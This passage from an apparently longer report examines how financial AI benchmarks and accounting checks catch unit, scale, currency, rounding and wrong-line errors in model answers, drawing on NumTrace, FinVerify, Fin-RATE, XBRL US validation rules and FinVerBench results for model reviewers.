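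| An interest rate of 5.2% | 5.0% | 4% | reject | reject | reject | accept |

The third and fourth rows show why no tolerance works for everything. In one, the model used a sound method but rounded too early, and in the other it reported the wrong debt. The differences are almost the same size, so a program that checks only the final number can't reliably accept the first and reject the second.

**Exact-match scoring can mark sound reasoning as wrong.** On XFinBench problems without tables, o1 matched the reference answer exactly in 34.2% of cases and came within 0.5% of it in 62.0%. Human experts, who answered a sample of the questions, scored 63.8% on exact matches and 77.6% with the tolerance. Exact-match scoring counts all these near misses as failures, including those where the person or model only rounded at a different step from the textbook.

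A lenient tolerance lets through errors that matter. A 5% tolerance would accept an interest rate of 5.2% instead of 5.0%, but on $1 billion of debt those 20 basis points add $2 million a year in interest. Xie and colleagues justify their 5% tolerance by pointing to auditors, who often treat differences below 5% of a figure such as annual earnings as too small to matter. But auditors apply that threshold to a whole company's accounts, so it does not justify a 5% error in each customer's interest or in each step of a calculation.

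The team also tested how the choice of tolerance affected its scores. It compared the scores with experts' ratings of the reasoning in 100 answers, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the rankings match perfectly. The correlation was 0.54 with no tolerance, 0.64 at 5% and 0.59 at 75%. The 75% tolerance did better than none, even though it would accept a payment of $1,000 in place of $4,000. The comparison measures how well the scores reflect the quality of the reasoning, so it provides little evidence about which tolerance identifies correct numbers.

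### How graders treat a factor of 100

FinChain uses a language model to extract numbers from text so that a program can compare them. It instructs the model to remove commas, dollar signs and percent signs, so an answer of 34% becomes 34. The program then rejects a correct answer if the reference is 0.34, and it can't distinguish 34% from $34 if the reference is 34.

This problem occurs in FinanceBench, a benchmark of questions about company filings. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) describes an audit of the 150 public questions. The release stores the reference answers in two places, and the audit could compare them as numbers in 51 cases. In 15 of these, all percentage questions, the two copies differ by a factor of exactly 100. For example, the dataset file has "1.9%" and the test result files have 0.019.

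The mismatch is between two copies of the reference answer. Both are correct, because 1.9% equals 0.019, and they conflict only if a program drops the percent sign. Tesseract Academy also checked 1,617 model answers for percentages given as ratios and found none. People labelled the original 2,400 model answers by hand, so the mismatch is mainly a risk for anyone who later grades new answers automatically.

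A grader can avoid this problem by accepting any answer that matches the reference after multiplying or dividing by 100. It would then treat 1.9 and 0.019 as the same, but it would also accept real errors. The Dutch pump maker's correct royalty is €1,215,500, and the grader would also accept €121,550,000 and €12,155. Limiting the rule to questions about percentages would exclude both of these errors, but the grader would still accept a default rate of 50% when the correct rate is 0.5%.

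According to Tang and colleagues, the FinanceMath benchmark ignores units and signs when grading, so it can accept a profit of $3 million, or just $3, when the correct answer is a loss of $3 million.

Patronus AI, the company behind FinanceBench, recommends an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. The company explains in its documentation that some reference answers are long, so comparing meaning works better than requiring an exact match. A judge can recognise that 1.9% and 0.019 are equal, but it may not apply the same tolerance every time. FinMTM also uses a judge for its conversations, which gives each reply five equally weighted marks. Only one of them is for data accuracy, so a reply with a wrong unit could still earn most of the marks for that turn.

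Tang and colleagues removed much of the ambiguity from four existing sets of problems by specifying the unit, the percentage form, the sign and the number of decimal places in each question. One problem in their benchmark asks for an investor's return from a hedge fund in millions of dollars, to two decimal places, so the answer is 32.21 rather than 32,208,000 or 32.2.

After the revision, DeepSeek-R1's score on one of the sets, CodeFinQA, rose from 60.9% to 87.4%, even though the tolerance was five times stricter. The team had changed only 14.2% of the questions or reference answers, too few to explain the whole 26.5-point rise. Most of the rest probably came from clearer rules about the form of the answer. On FinanceMath, the team changed 30% of the problems, and DeepSeek-R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in reasoning, grew from 12.5 to 24 percentage points, so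 the old questions and grading rules had understated the gap by about half.

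## How often agents make these errors

Estimates of how many mistakes involve units or scale vary widely. Such errors made up 57% of the wrong values that passed Nandula's checks, but 2% to 8% of the errors that Xie and colleagues counted in six models. Neither study tested agents that had to search for their own data. Two studies from 2026 did, and both suggest that agents rarely miscopy digits or get the arithmetic wrong, and that their most common mistake is using the wrong figure.

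### How NumTrace judges a number

Zhu and colleagues published NumTrace in October 2026. It has 540 questions about a fixed collection of 2,163 documents, nearly all of them SEC filings. Of these questions, 120 concern financial statements, 200 concern deferred pay (money that executives have earned but will receive later) and 220 concern shareholdings reported on Form 13F. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each answered every question once.

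For each question, the model wrote up to six search queries and received five passages per query. It quoted the lines it would use, chose a scale for each figure and wrote a formula for each answer. A program did the arithmetic, and the model then wrote a short report that cited a source for every number.

A scoring program gave each number three verdicts:

- Value: the digits match the cited source, and any calculation gives the stated result.
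- Binding: the number refers to what the report says it does.
- Support: the source is authoritative and up to date, and backs both the number and its meaning.

The value verdict does not account for scale. The program multiplies the printed number by 0.001, 1, 1,000, one million and one billion, and passes the agent's number if any result is within half a unit of the last digit the agent wrote. In the JPMorgan Chase case, the filing printed 542 and Claude wrote "$0.54 million", which is $540,000. One unit in the last digit of 0.54 million is $10,000, so the tolerance is $5,000. Multiplying 542 by 1,000 gives 542,000, which is 2,000 away, so Claude's number passes on value. It fails on binding because the scale is wrong.

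Zhu and colleagues call it a "right number, wrong account" error when a number passes on value but fails on binding. The error rate is the share of the N numbers with this error, (1/N) Σ V*ᵢ*(1 − B*ᵢ*), where V*ᵢ* is 1 if number *i* passes on value and 0 if it fails, and B*ᵢ* is the same for binding.

The two pass rates alone don't determine the error rate. Suppose 90 of 100 numbers pass on value and 90 pass on binding. The error rate is zero if the same ten numbers fail both checks, but 10% if ten fail on value and a different ten fail on binding.

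### What the agents got wrong

The program could score 4,369 numbers from the three agents. The table shows the percentage that passed each check and, in the last column, the percentage with the right digits but the wrong meaning.

| Questions about | Agent | Value | Binding | Support | Right digits, wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Claude | 98.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 1.8 |
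| | GPT | 99.6 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 0.7 |
| | DeepSeek | 91.6 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 5.4 |
| Deferred pay | Claude | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 1.0 |
| | GPT | 99.1 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| | DeepSeek | 98.4 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 6.2 |
| Form 13F | Claude | 97.9 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 18.2 |
| | GPT | 97.7 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 17.3 |
| | DeepSeek | 92.9 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 34.3 |
| All | Claude | 99.0 | 93.8 | 92.4 | 6.2 |
| | GPT | 98.8 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
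| | DeepSeek | 95.2 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 14.9 |

Most of the numbers that failed a check had the right digits but the wrong meaning: 90 of 110 for Claude (81.8%), 71 of 92 for GPT (77.2%) and 233 of 345 for DeepSeek (67.5%). These shares are high partly because the scoring rules count scale errors as errors of meaning, along with correct calculations that give the wrong answer. For example, DeepSeek correctly subtracted two values of Jefferies Financial Group's Alphabet shares, but the question was about the group's largest holding, which was a fund. Leaving out cases where the only fault was a wrong answer of this kind lowers the shares to 72%, 62% and 54%.

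Questions asking for the combined holding of an investment group accounted for 172 of the 394 right-digit errors, though they were 60 of the 540 questions. In half of those 172 errors, the agent reported one firm's own holding. Claude, for instance, gave Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the holding of the whole Prudential group, which had 28,526,203. Without the group questions, the overall rate of right-digit errors would fall from 9.0% to 5.5%, so that rate depends heavily on which questions the benchmark includes. The error rate on the group questions is uncertain because they cover only nine groups.

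### How many were unit errors

Concept errors, such as reporting the wrong line of the accounts, were the most common type for every agent. Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of unit errors, but their other figures allow an estimate. Of the 394 right-digit errors, 64% were concept errors, 13% were period errors and 12% were entity or scope errors. The remaining 11%, or about 43 numbers, would be unit errors, which is about 1% of all the numbers scored. The true count could differ because a number can fail in several ways at once, and the percentages may not treat those cases separately.

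Forty of the questions directly tested Form 13F's switch from thousands of dollars to whole dollars, which applies to reports filed since 3 January 2023. According to the SEC, managers have 45 days after a quarter ends to file, so reports for September 2022 normally used thousands and those for December 2022 used dollars. If a holding rose from $150 million to $160 million between those dates, the two reports would show 150,000 and 160,000,000. An agent that subtracted the printed numbers would find an increase of $159.85 million instead of $10 million.

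Software that reads the filings can make the same mistake. The filing system update described in the SEC's *EDGAR Release 22.4.1* changed the unit of the data field "value" without renaming the field, so a program has to check the filing date to interpret it. In NumTrace, the text of the holdings included the filing date, so an agent that knew the rule could apply it.

The agents mostly avoided this mistake. On these 40 questions, Claude made right-digit errors in 3 of 41 scored numbers, GPT in 1 of 45 and DeepSeek in 12 of 58. The overall rate was 11%, though some of the 16 errors may not have involved the unit. The rate was 18% on questions about a manager's three largest holdings, where the search often missed some of the evidence, and 55% on the group questions.

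Some managers may have used the wrong unit themselves. In 13 quarterly reports, share prices imply a different unit from the one the SEC's rule requires. NumTrace follows the rule here, so it would fail an agent that used share prices to work out the holding's actual value.

### Errors in the scoring

The scoring program at first passed only 70.8% of Claude's numbers on binding. Zhu and colleagues examined 224 failures and found that errors in the program had caused 172 of them. For example, it misread some periods written in free text and treated some refusals as missing answers. After the team fixed 18 kinds of error in the program, Claude's pass rate rose to 93.8% with no change to its answers. In a new sample of 78 failures, program errors had caused only two.

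The first version therefore made Claude's failure rate look almost five times as high as it was. The team corrected it by studying Claude's answers, then scored the other two agents with the same program, so the corrections may suit Claude better than the other two.

A financial analyst then checked 360 of the numbers against the filings. When the results are weighted to represent all the scored numbers, 88.0% pass on binding by the analyst's judgement and 90.6% by the program's. About a fifth of the numbers that the program failed on binding were correct, and about 5% of those it passed were wrong. This 5% is larger than the estimated 1% rate of unit errors, so that estimate is only a rough guide. The analyst had also seen labels from two language models, which may have influenced some decisions.

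The analyst found even fewer copying errors than the program did. The program marked 31 numbers in the sample as having the wrong value, but the analyst judged 26 of them correct. The weighted results suggest that about 0.3% of all scored numbers had wrong digits or arithmetic.

A benchmark that compares only final answers would have missed 37 of the right-digit errors, because the number happened to equal the correct answer. In one of them, an agent answering a question about Apple's deferred pay plan in fiscal 2022 took the 50% limit from the fiscal 2024 document. The answer was still correct because the limit was the same in both years.

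The error rates also depend on how often an agent declines to answer. Claude and GPT declined to give about one in six of the requested items, and DeepSeek about one in 30. If Claude and GPT declined mainly where they would have made mistakes, declining lowered their error rates. Zhu and colleagues do not rank the agents, partly for this reason.

### The causes of 190 wrong answers

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 190 wrong answers to find out which errors a checker for financial agents would need to catch. The answers came from agents built on five models and tested on Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning*, a benchmark whose questions take 12 steps on average. For each answer, a language model read the agent's recorded steps and chose one category for the earliest cause of the error.

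| Category | What it includes | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Financial method | Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Comparability | Mismatched entity, unit, measure or accounting basis | 8 | 4.2% |
| Period | Wrong, outdated, future or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Accounting | Wrong arithmetic or sign, or a broken accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% |

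Only two of the 190 errors were mainly about arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. One agent calculated −27 + 21 = −6 for the change in Citibank's pension expense, then reported an increase of $6 million. Mismatched units were the main cause of at most eight errors, and probably fewer, because the comparability category also covers mismatched companies, measures and accounting bases.

Many of the source errors resemble the concept errors in NumTrace. An agent asked about Walmart's operations used a table of total pre-tax income instead of income from continuing operations. It reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Another agent divided a Caterpillar segment's revenue by the wrong total and got 19.1% instead of 17.5%, although it had found both totals. Repeating these calculations would not have revealed either mistake.

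These counts may understate unit errors because they include only the earliest cause of each wrong answer. If an agent opens the wrong table and then reads thousands as millions, that adds one source error and no unit error. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified each answer in a single call, and nobody checked the classifications.

The benchmark may also make unit errors less likely. Snorkel AI converted the tables in the filings into a database, so the agents could look up figures without reading them from a page. If the database stores all amounts in the same scale, agents have little chance to misread the scale. Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the answers against a reference, and the 190 errors exclude any small unit or rounding errors it missed. The benchmark has only 79 questions, so several of the 190 errors may come from the same difficult question.

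### Fin-RATE's categories for units and precision

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates unit errors from precision errors. It tests 17 models on 7,500 questions about US filings from 2020 to 2025. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies and a third follow one company over several years.

The team sorts errors into 13 types. "Numerical precision" covers small but relevant errors in rounding, tolerance or percentage points. "Units and scales" covers misused units, confusion between ratios and absolute amounts, and wrong currencies. Wrong time periods and faulty calculations with the right inputs are separate types.

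The precision and unit categories appear only in the paper's charts, and its text gives no frequency for either. For questions about several years, the paper attributes 35.4% of errors to misunderstanding the question and 5.0% to using the wrong period.

Jiang and colleagues also report that models trained for finance made fewer precision, unit and calculation errors than general open models on questions about several companies or years. This doesn't necessarily mean that the finance models handled numbers better, because an empty reply can't contain such errors. When asked to compare companies, the finance models gave empty or irrelevant replies 37% of the time, compared with 24% for the general open models.

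Three language models judged each answer, and an error type counted if at least one of them named it. One answer can therefore count under several types, and a single mistaken judge can add a wrong one. The types also overlap. If a model writes $5 billion instead of $5 million, a judge could call this a scale error, a made-up number or both.

### Why the rates differ

Agents seem to make fewer unit errors than models that only extract figures, such as the one Farr and colleagues tested on 5,000 annual reports (described in Markelevich, 2025). The table compares the studies that give enough data to compare. The row for Zhu and colleagues uses the estimate of 43 unit errors. The 2.2% for Guan and colleagues is eight errors out of 357 answers.

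| Study | Task | Errors counted | Share of all answers | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farr and colleagues | Extract items from reports in plain text | Scale | 8.2% | 45% |
| Nandula | Extract items from three supplied pages | Scale or unit | 5.4% | 57% of wrong values that passed the checks |
| Xie and colleagues | Calculate from figures in the question | Unit or precision | 1.5–6.0% | 2–8% |
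| Zhu and colleagues | Search filings and report figures | Unit | About 1% of numbers | About 8% |
| Guan and colleagues | Answer multi-step questions from a database | Comparability, including units | 2.2% | 4.2% |

The rates range from about 1% to 8% of all answers. They vary much more as a share of errors, because that share also depends on how many other mistakes a model makes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, with 20 unit errors and 180 other errors. Unit errors are then 10% of all errors. If a better search tool halves the other errors, the share of unit errors rises to 18%, even though the model still makes 20 of them.

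Guo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by examining the same number of wrong answers from each model. In these samples, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had some of the highest proportions of errors in combining information. The comparison shows which mistakes are typical of a model, but not how often a user would encounter them.

The tasks also differ in how many ways a model can go wrong before it reads the scale. An extraction test gives the model the right report or pages, while an agent that searches for itself can choose the wrong document, company or line.

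NumTrace also instructed its agents to record any statement of units in the document and to choose a scale for each figure before calculating. An agent without these instructions might make more unit errors. Nandula tested small open models, while Zhu and colleagues used much newer and more capable ones. The studies don't show how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to the task.

Even if every study used the same answers, the labelling rules would make the results differ. Suppose an agent reports Exxon Mobil's current debt as $4.892 million instead of $4.955 billion because it took the wrong line of the accounts and read millions as thousands. NumTrace would accept the digits but could record both a concept error and a unit error. Guan and colleagues would record only the earliest cause, probably as a source error. Xie and colleagues would also give the answer one label, while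 Jiang and colleagues could label it as having the wrong measure, the wrong scale and a made-up number.

Even a 1% error rate can affect many reports, because a financial report usually contains many numbers. If each number has a 1% chance of a unit error and the errors are independent, a report with 20 numbers has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

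## Which errors accounting checks catch and which they pass

Accounting software tests numbers by comparing them with each other or with fixed limits. These checks take little computation and don't need a reference answer. However, they only catch errors that change the relation they test, and a wrong scale or currency often doesn't change it.

The Data Quality Committee of XBRL US publishes checks of this kind for the labelled data in company filings. The June 2026 version of XBRL US's *Approved Validation Rules* lists 196 of them, and some filing software providers have built them into their products.

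### What the checks test

Bookkeepers record every transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. When the Dutch pump maker pays its royalty of €1,215,500, it debits royalty expense and credits its bank account. If someone enters a different amount on one side, total debits no longer equal total credits, and the books don't balance. But if an agent supplies a single amount and the software writes it on both sides, the books balance even if that amount is wrong, such as €121,550,000.

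On a balance sheet, assets must equal liabilities plus equity. XBRL US's *Element Values Are Equal* (2015) tests this and several related equations. In its example, a company reports assets of $340 million but liabilities and equity of $350 million. The rule does not run if a filing leaves out a figure it requires, so such a check cannot catch an error when an agent reports only one number from a balance sheet.

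Subtotals must equal the sum of the items beneath them. XBRL US's *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022) gives the example of a company that reports operating cash flow of $16,373,000 when the items add up to $117,309,000. Most of the gap seems to come from one wrong sign, which adds the $50,368,000 the company paid out to originate mortgage loans instead of subtracting it. The XBRL US check tests only the current period, so it cannot catch a mistake in last year's column. Filings often show earlier periods incompletely, and testing them would produce a long list of false alarms that made the real errors hard to find.

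Some figures appear in more than one financial statement. The profit on the income statement should match the profit at the top of the cash flow statement, and the closing cash there should match the cash on the balance sheet. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), a benchmark with planted errors, uses these links and also compares each year's opening balances with the previous year's closing ones. XBRL US's *Dimensional Equivalents* (2017) checks that a figure has the same value inside a table and outside it. These checks catch an error when a model misreads a figure in only one place, but they miss it if the model copies the misread figure everywhere.

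A bank reconciliation compares the company's books with the bank's own list of payments. It shows a mismatch if the books list a royalty of €1,215,500 but the bank sent €12,155. But the records match if the agent both sent and recorded €12,155. The company then learns of the error only when the patent owner complains or somebody compares the payment with the contract.

Reviewers also compare figures with those of the previous period and look into any change above a threshold, such as 10%. One of XBRL US's rules compares periods of different lengths and flags, for example, sales that are higher for one quarter than for the whole year. This catches quarterly sales that are 1,000 times too large but misses those that are 1,000 times too small.

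### Errors that keep the accounts in balance

Suppose the pump maker has assets *A* of €60 million, liabilities *L* of €36 million and equity *E* of €24 million. Its accounts are in thousands, but a model reads them as millions, so every amount is *k* = 1,000 times too large. *A* = *L* + *E* implies *kA* = *kL* + *kE*, so the balance sheet still balances. Subtotals, links between statements, and debits and credits still agree for the same reason.

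Ratios between two amounts don't change either, because *kL*/*kA* = *L*/*A*. The company's liabilities are 60% of its assets at either scale. Growth rates also stay the same if the model misreads both years by the same factor.

If the model misreads only the liabilities, assets are €60 million but liabilities plus equity come to €36,024 million. The gap is (*k* − 1)*L*, or €35,964 million, which is far outside any sensible tolerance. The ratio of liabilities to assets becomes *k* times too large, 600 instead of 0.6. The mistake is therefore harder to catch when the model makes it throughout than when it makes it once.

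A check can catch a uniform error only if it uses at least one number that the error doesn't affect. Earnings per share can be that number, because companies normally report it without a multiplier. XBRL US's *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026), in force since June 2026, divides income by the number of shares and compares the result with the reported earnings per share. It accepts any difference that rounding could explain, plus a further cent per share. In its example, a company with income of $123,000 and 100,000 shares reports earnings of $1.25 per share, but the calculation gives $1.23, so the rule flags the figure.

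If the pump maker earned €2.4 million and has 2 million shares, it reports earnings of €1.20 per share. A model that reads the income as €2.4 billion would get €1,200 per share, and the check would catch the error. But some companies also print their share counts in thousands. If the model misreads both numbers by the same factor, it divides €2.4 billion by 2 billion shares and gets €1.20 again, so the check misses the error.

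A fixed limit can also catch a uniform error, though only for companies of certain sizes. To find filings in which every amount has the wrong scale, XBRL US's *Balance Sheet Numerical Scaling* (2024) flags a larger listed company if no figure on its balance sheet exceeds $1 million. If amounts were filed 1,000 times too small, a company with assets of $400 million would show $400,000 and be flagged, but one with assets of $4 billion would show $4 million and pass. Amounts 1,000 times too large pass because the rule has no upper limit.

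A balance sheet that mixes currencies can also balance. Suppose a model adds a European group's assets of €100 million to its American subsidiary's $54 million without converting them. At an illustrative rate of $1.08 per euro, the total should be €150 million, but the model gets 154 million. If it adds liabilities and equity the same way, the combined balance sheet still balances, because the sum of two balanced sheets is balanced.

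### Why a wrong currency can pass a comparison with last year

At an exchange rate of $1.08 per euro, an agent that records a bill for $1,080,000 as €1,080,000 overstates it by 8%, below a reviewer's 10% threshold. An agent that records a €1,000,000 bill as $1,000,000 understates it by about 7.4%.

Whether the threshold catches the error depends on how much the true amount changed over the year. If it grew by a fraction *g*, the recorded amount appears to have grown by 1.08(1 + *g*) − 1. A true 3% rise looks like an 11.2% rise, which the reviewer would investigate. A true 5% fall looks like a 2.6% rise. The recorded change stays within 10% for any true change between a 16.7% fall and a 1.9% rise, so the reviewer could miss a 15% fall that they would otherwise have questioned.

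Lowering the threshold to 5% would catch more of these errors, but it would also flag many ordinary changes. If the agent made the same mistake last year, the comparison shows the correct growth rate, so no threshold would catch the error.

### Range limits

XBRL stores 15% as 0.15. XBRL US's *Invalid Value for Percentage Items* (2020) flags values above 10 (1,000%), except for effective tax rates. The rule catches a 15% growth rate entered as 15, but it accepts a 5% growth rate entered as 5, which means 500%. An entry that is 100 times too large therefore fails only if the correct rate is above 10%.

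An entry that is 100 times too small passes any upper limit that the correct figure would pass. The pump maker's revenue grew by 15%, from €42.28 million to €48.62 million, but an agent might report growth of 0.15%. No lower limit could reliably catch this, because companies do sometimes grow by 0.15%. Recalculating the rate from the two revenue figures would expose the mistake.

Range limits work better for figures that vary little. Capital ratios compare a bank's capital with its assets, often weighted by risk, and XBRL US's *Bank Measures Less than One Percent* (2023) flags any below 1%. It would catch a ratio of 12% entered as 0.12%, but not as 1.2%. A lower limit of *a* and an upper limit of *b* are certain to catch an error by a factor of *k* only if *b*/*a* is less than *k*. Limits of 5% and 50% would catch every hundredfold error in a correct ratio within that range, because *b*/*a*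 is 10.

Company sizes vary far more than bank ratios. XBRL US's *Scaling Error in EntityPublicFloat* (2025), which took effect in December 2025, checks the market value of a company's publicly held shares. The basic limits are $1 million and $10 trillion for standard filers, a ten-million-fold range, and $1,000 and $250 million for small businesses.

The entry of $78 instead of $78 million would fail under either set of limits. An entry of $78,000 would fail for a standard filer but pass for a small business. The entry of $8 billion instead of $800 million would pass the basic limits. An additional limit of $2.5 billion might catch it, but only if the company's revenue suggested it was too small for such a value. The rule also lets small companies with revenue below $100 million report values between $250 million and $700 million, because some of them are worth that much. For these companies,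 a tenfold error from $40 million to $400 million would pass.

### How rounding makes room for errors

Suppose four divisions each earn €1.4 million and the accounts are rounded to the nearest million. Each division appears as 1, so the rounded items add up to 4, but the total of €5.6 million appears as 6.

Each rounded number can differ from the true one by up to half a unit, so the gap between a rounded total and the sum of its *n* rounded items is at most (*n* + 1)/2 units. This limit is 2.5 units for four items and 10.5 for 20. Because rounded figures differ by whole units, a check on 20 items in millions must allow a gap of 10 million to avoid ever rejecting correct accounts, and it will then also accept some real errors of that size.

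In practice, most rounding differences cancel out. If they are independent and evenly spread, the typical gap for 20 items is about √(21/12), or 1.3 units, and it rarely exceeds 3. A firm could set the tolerance at 3 and accept an occasional false alarm, but the check could still pass with the pump maker's whole €1.2 million royalty missing.

XBRL US sets a tolerance of 2 units for its balance sheet and cash flow equations, which is what the formula gives for three items, the most that any listed equation adds. The rule also rounds both sides to the coarser precision before comparing them. It treats 3 million, stated to the nearest million, as equal to 3,100,000, and would likewise accept 3,400,000. A company that labels a figure as less precise than it is therefore makes the check more lenient.

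An absolute tolerance can be stricter than a percentage tolerance. Claude's answer for Exxon Mobil's current debt was 63 units too low, which a 2% tolerance accepts but a subtotal check with a tolerance of 10 units would reject. The subtotal check would also need Exxon Mobil's other current liabilities.

### Errors against checks

The table assumes that a wrong scale changes amounts by a factor of 1,000, that a wrong currency changes them by about 8%, and that each check includes the incorrect figure. It omits the check that debits equal credits, which passes in every row if the same wrong amount is entered on both sides.

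| Error | Identities and subtotals | Recalculated ratios | Bank reconciliation | Range limits | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every amount at the wrong scale | Passed: both sides change by the same factor | Sometimes caught: needs a figure with the right scale, such as a share count | Caught: the bank shows full amounts | Sometimes caught: depends on company size | Sometimes caught: passes if last year has the same error |
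| One amount at the wrong scale | Caught: only one side changes | Caught: the ratio shifts 1,000-fold | Sometimes caught: passes if the agent also paid the wrong amount | Sometimes caught: depends on the limits | Caught: the amount jumps 1,000-fold |
| Every amount in the wrong currency | Passed: both sides change by the same factor | Passed: the factor cancels out | Sometimes caught: needs a comparison of currencies as well as digits | Passed: 8% is small beside the range | Sometimes caught: depends on the true change |
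| One amount in the wrong currency | Sometimes caught: passes if the error enters both sides | Caught: the ratio shifts by about 8% | Sometimes caught: passes if the agent also paid the wrong amount | Passed: 8% is small beside the range | Sometimes caught: depends on the true change |
| A percentage wrong by a factor of 100 | Passed: the percentage is not part of a sum | Caught: the underlying amounts give the right rate | Passed: the bank records amounts, not rates | Sometimes caught: low rates look normal | Sometimes caught: works if the rate is usually stable |
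| A figure rounded too early | Sometimes caught: depends on the tolerance | Sometimes caught: depends on the tolerance | Sometimes caught: passes if the agent paid the rounded amount | Passed: the change is too small | Passed: the change is too small |
| An amount from the wrong line | Sometimes caught: needs the other items in the sum | Sometimes caught: depends on the difference | Passed: an entry in the wrong account still matches the payment | Passed: the amount is plausible | Sometimes caught: similar lines have similar amounts |

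Recalculating a ratio is the best of these checks for percentages, but it only works if the inputs are correct. If an agent gets a wrong ratio by dividing two wrong amounts, repeating the division gives the same ratio, so the check passes.

Figures from the wrong period are also hard to catch. In Nandula's test, 30% of the wrong values that passed the quotation check came from another period or column of the right line. If a model copies last year's revenue into this year's column, a comparison with last year shows no change, so no threshold flags it. If the model copies the whole column, the totals in that column still add up.

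### Scaling errors in filings made by people

Companies made scaling errors in their filings long before language models read them. *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors* reports an early estimate by Calcbench, a financial data company, that about 8% to 12% of filings had scale errors, such as 5 instead of 5,000. In 2015, the company's co-founder Alex Rapp told Compliance Week that these were still the most common problem and that many filers were not checking for them. But Calcbench had also estimated early on that about half of filings had wrong signs, so which error is most common depends on what the analyst counts.

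The SEC's reminders suggest that the problem persisted. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* (2024), a list the agency keeps up to date, includes notices from 2016, 2019 and 2022 about scaling and one from 2025 about public float. The notices give examples of errors but not the number of filings affected, so they don't show whether the error rate has fallen.

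SEC staff found some of these errors by comparing the number of shares a company reports on the cover page with the number on its balance sheet. The two may differ slightly because their dates differ. SEC's *Scaling Errors Between Entity Common Stock Shares Outstanding and Common Stock Shares* (2020) describes companies whose numbers differed more than a hundredfold, including some that had added three zeros to one of them. XBRL US's *Scale* (2020) automates the comparison and flags numbers that differ by a factor of more than 100, such as 9,076,832 and 9,076. This check misses a tenfold error and any error that affects both numbers equally.

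The SEC can also write to a company about such a mismatch, and its 2023 sample letter includes a comment on share counts with materially different values. Pryde's *XBRL US Data Quality Committee* explains that the committee works with the SEC to add the committee's rules for US accounting standards to the checks that EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, runs on each submission. But a company may publish flawed data even after an automatic warning. According to the SEC's *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure*, EDGAR keeps XBRL data that triggers only a warning, and the agency encourages the company to fix the problem in later filings. If the XBRL error is more serious, EDGAR removes the data or suspends the submission.

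Published rules seem to reduce the errors they target. CFA Institute's *SEC Filers’ Errors in XBRL Format Dropped 64%* (2016) reports that errors fell 64% after the committee released its first rules, which looked for problems such as wrong dates and negative values. The institute is a member of the committee, and the figure covers only errors the rules could detect.

Scaling errors are a small share of the errors the rules catch. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,545 error messages about 372 companies from 2020 to 2024, and none of the nine most common types came from a scaling rule. These counts can't show whether scaling errors have become rare, because they exclude errors the rules missed and some of the scaling rules took effect only in 2023 or later.

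Many of the flagged errors may also matter little to investors. Foshag (2025) studied annual reports that broke the committee's rules and found no evidence that share prices reflected information less efficiently. Foshag attributes this mainly to a weak link between rule errors and material loss of precision in the figures investors use. The rules can flag an unsuitable label on a correct number and may miss a balance sheet that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

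## Whether model and human reviewers notice

A human or model reviewer may still catch an error that gets past the accounting checks. Recall is the share of errors that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct documents that it flags. Judging a reviewer requires both measures, because one that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless.

### FinVerBench

Panda built FinVerBench from the annual reports of 43 S&P 500 companies. Each case contains a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement. In the altered cases, Panda changed one figure, nearly always by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes broke a sum within one statement, and others broke a link between two statements or between two years.

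The main comparison has 43 clean cases and 62 altered ones. Fourteen models received the same list of relations to check and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 sets of accounts, 20 of which contain an error.

| Reviewer | Altered cases flagged | Clean cases flagged | Errors flagged per 1,000 sets | False alarms per 1,000 sets |
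|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, altered figures rounded | 79.0% | 0% | 16 | 0 |
| Rule-based program | 51.6% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 10 | 205 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 13 | 502 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 19 | 729 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 17 | 820 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 20 | 934 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 20 | 934 |
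| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 20 | 980 |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean cases. Their arithmetic was usually right. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 described a real gap between numbers, but the gap had a harmless cause. The cases show only some of the lines in each statement. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in current assets that the case did not list.

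The instructions may have encouraged this mistake, because they listed simplified sums as relations to check. Panda has written a version of the instructions that warns models about missing lines, but has not reported how models perform with it. A calculator would not help, since it would confirm the gap. Newer models did not do better either. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged every clean case.

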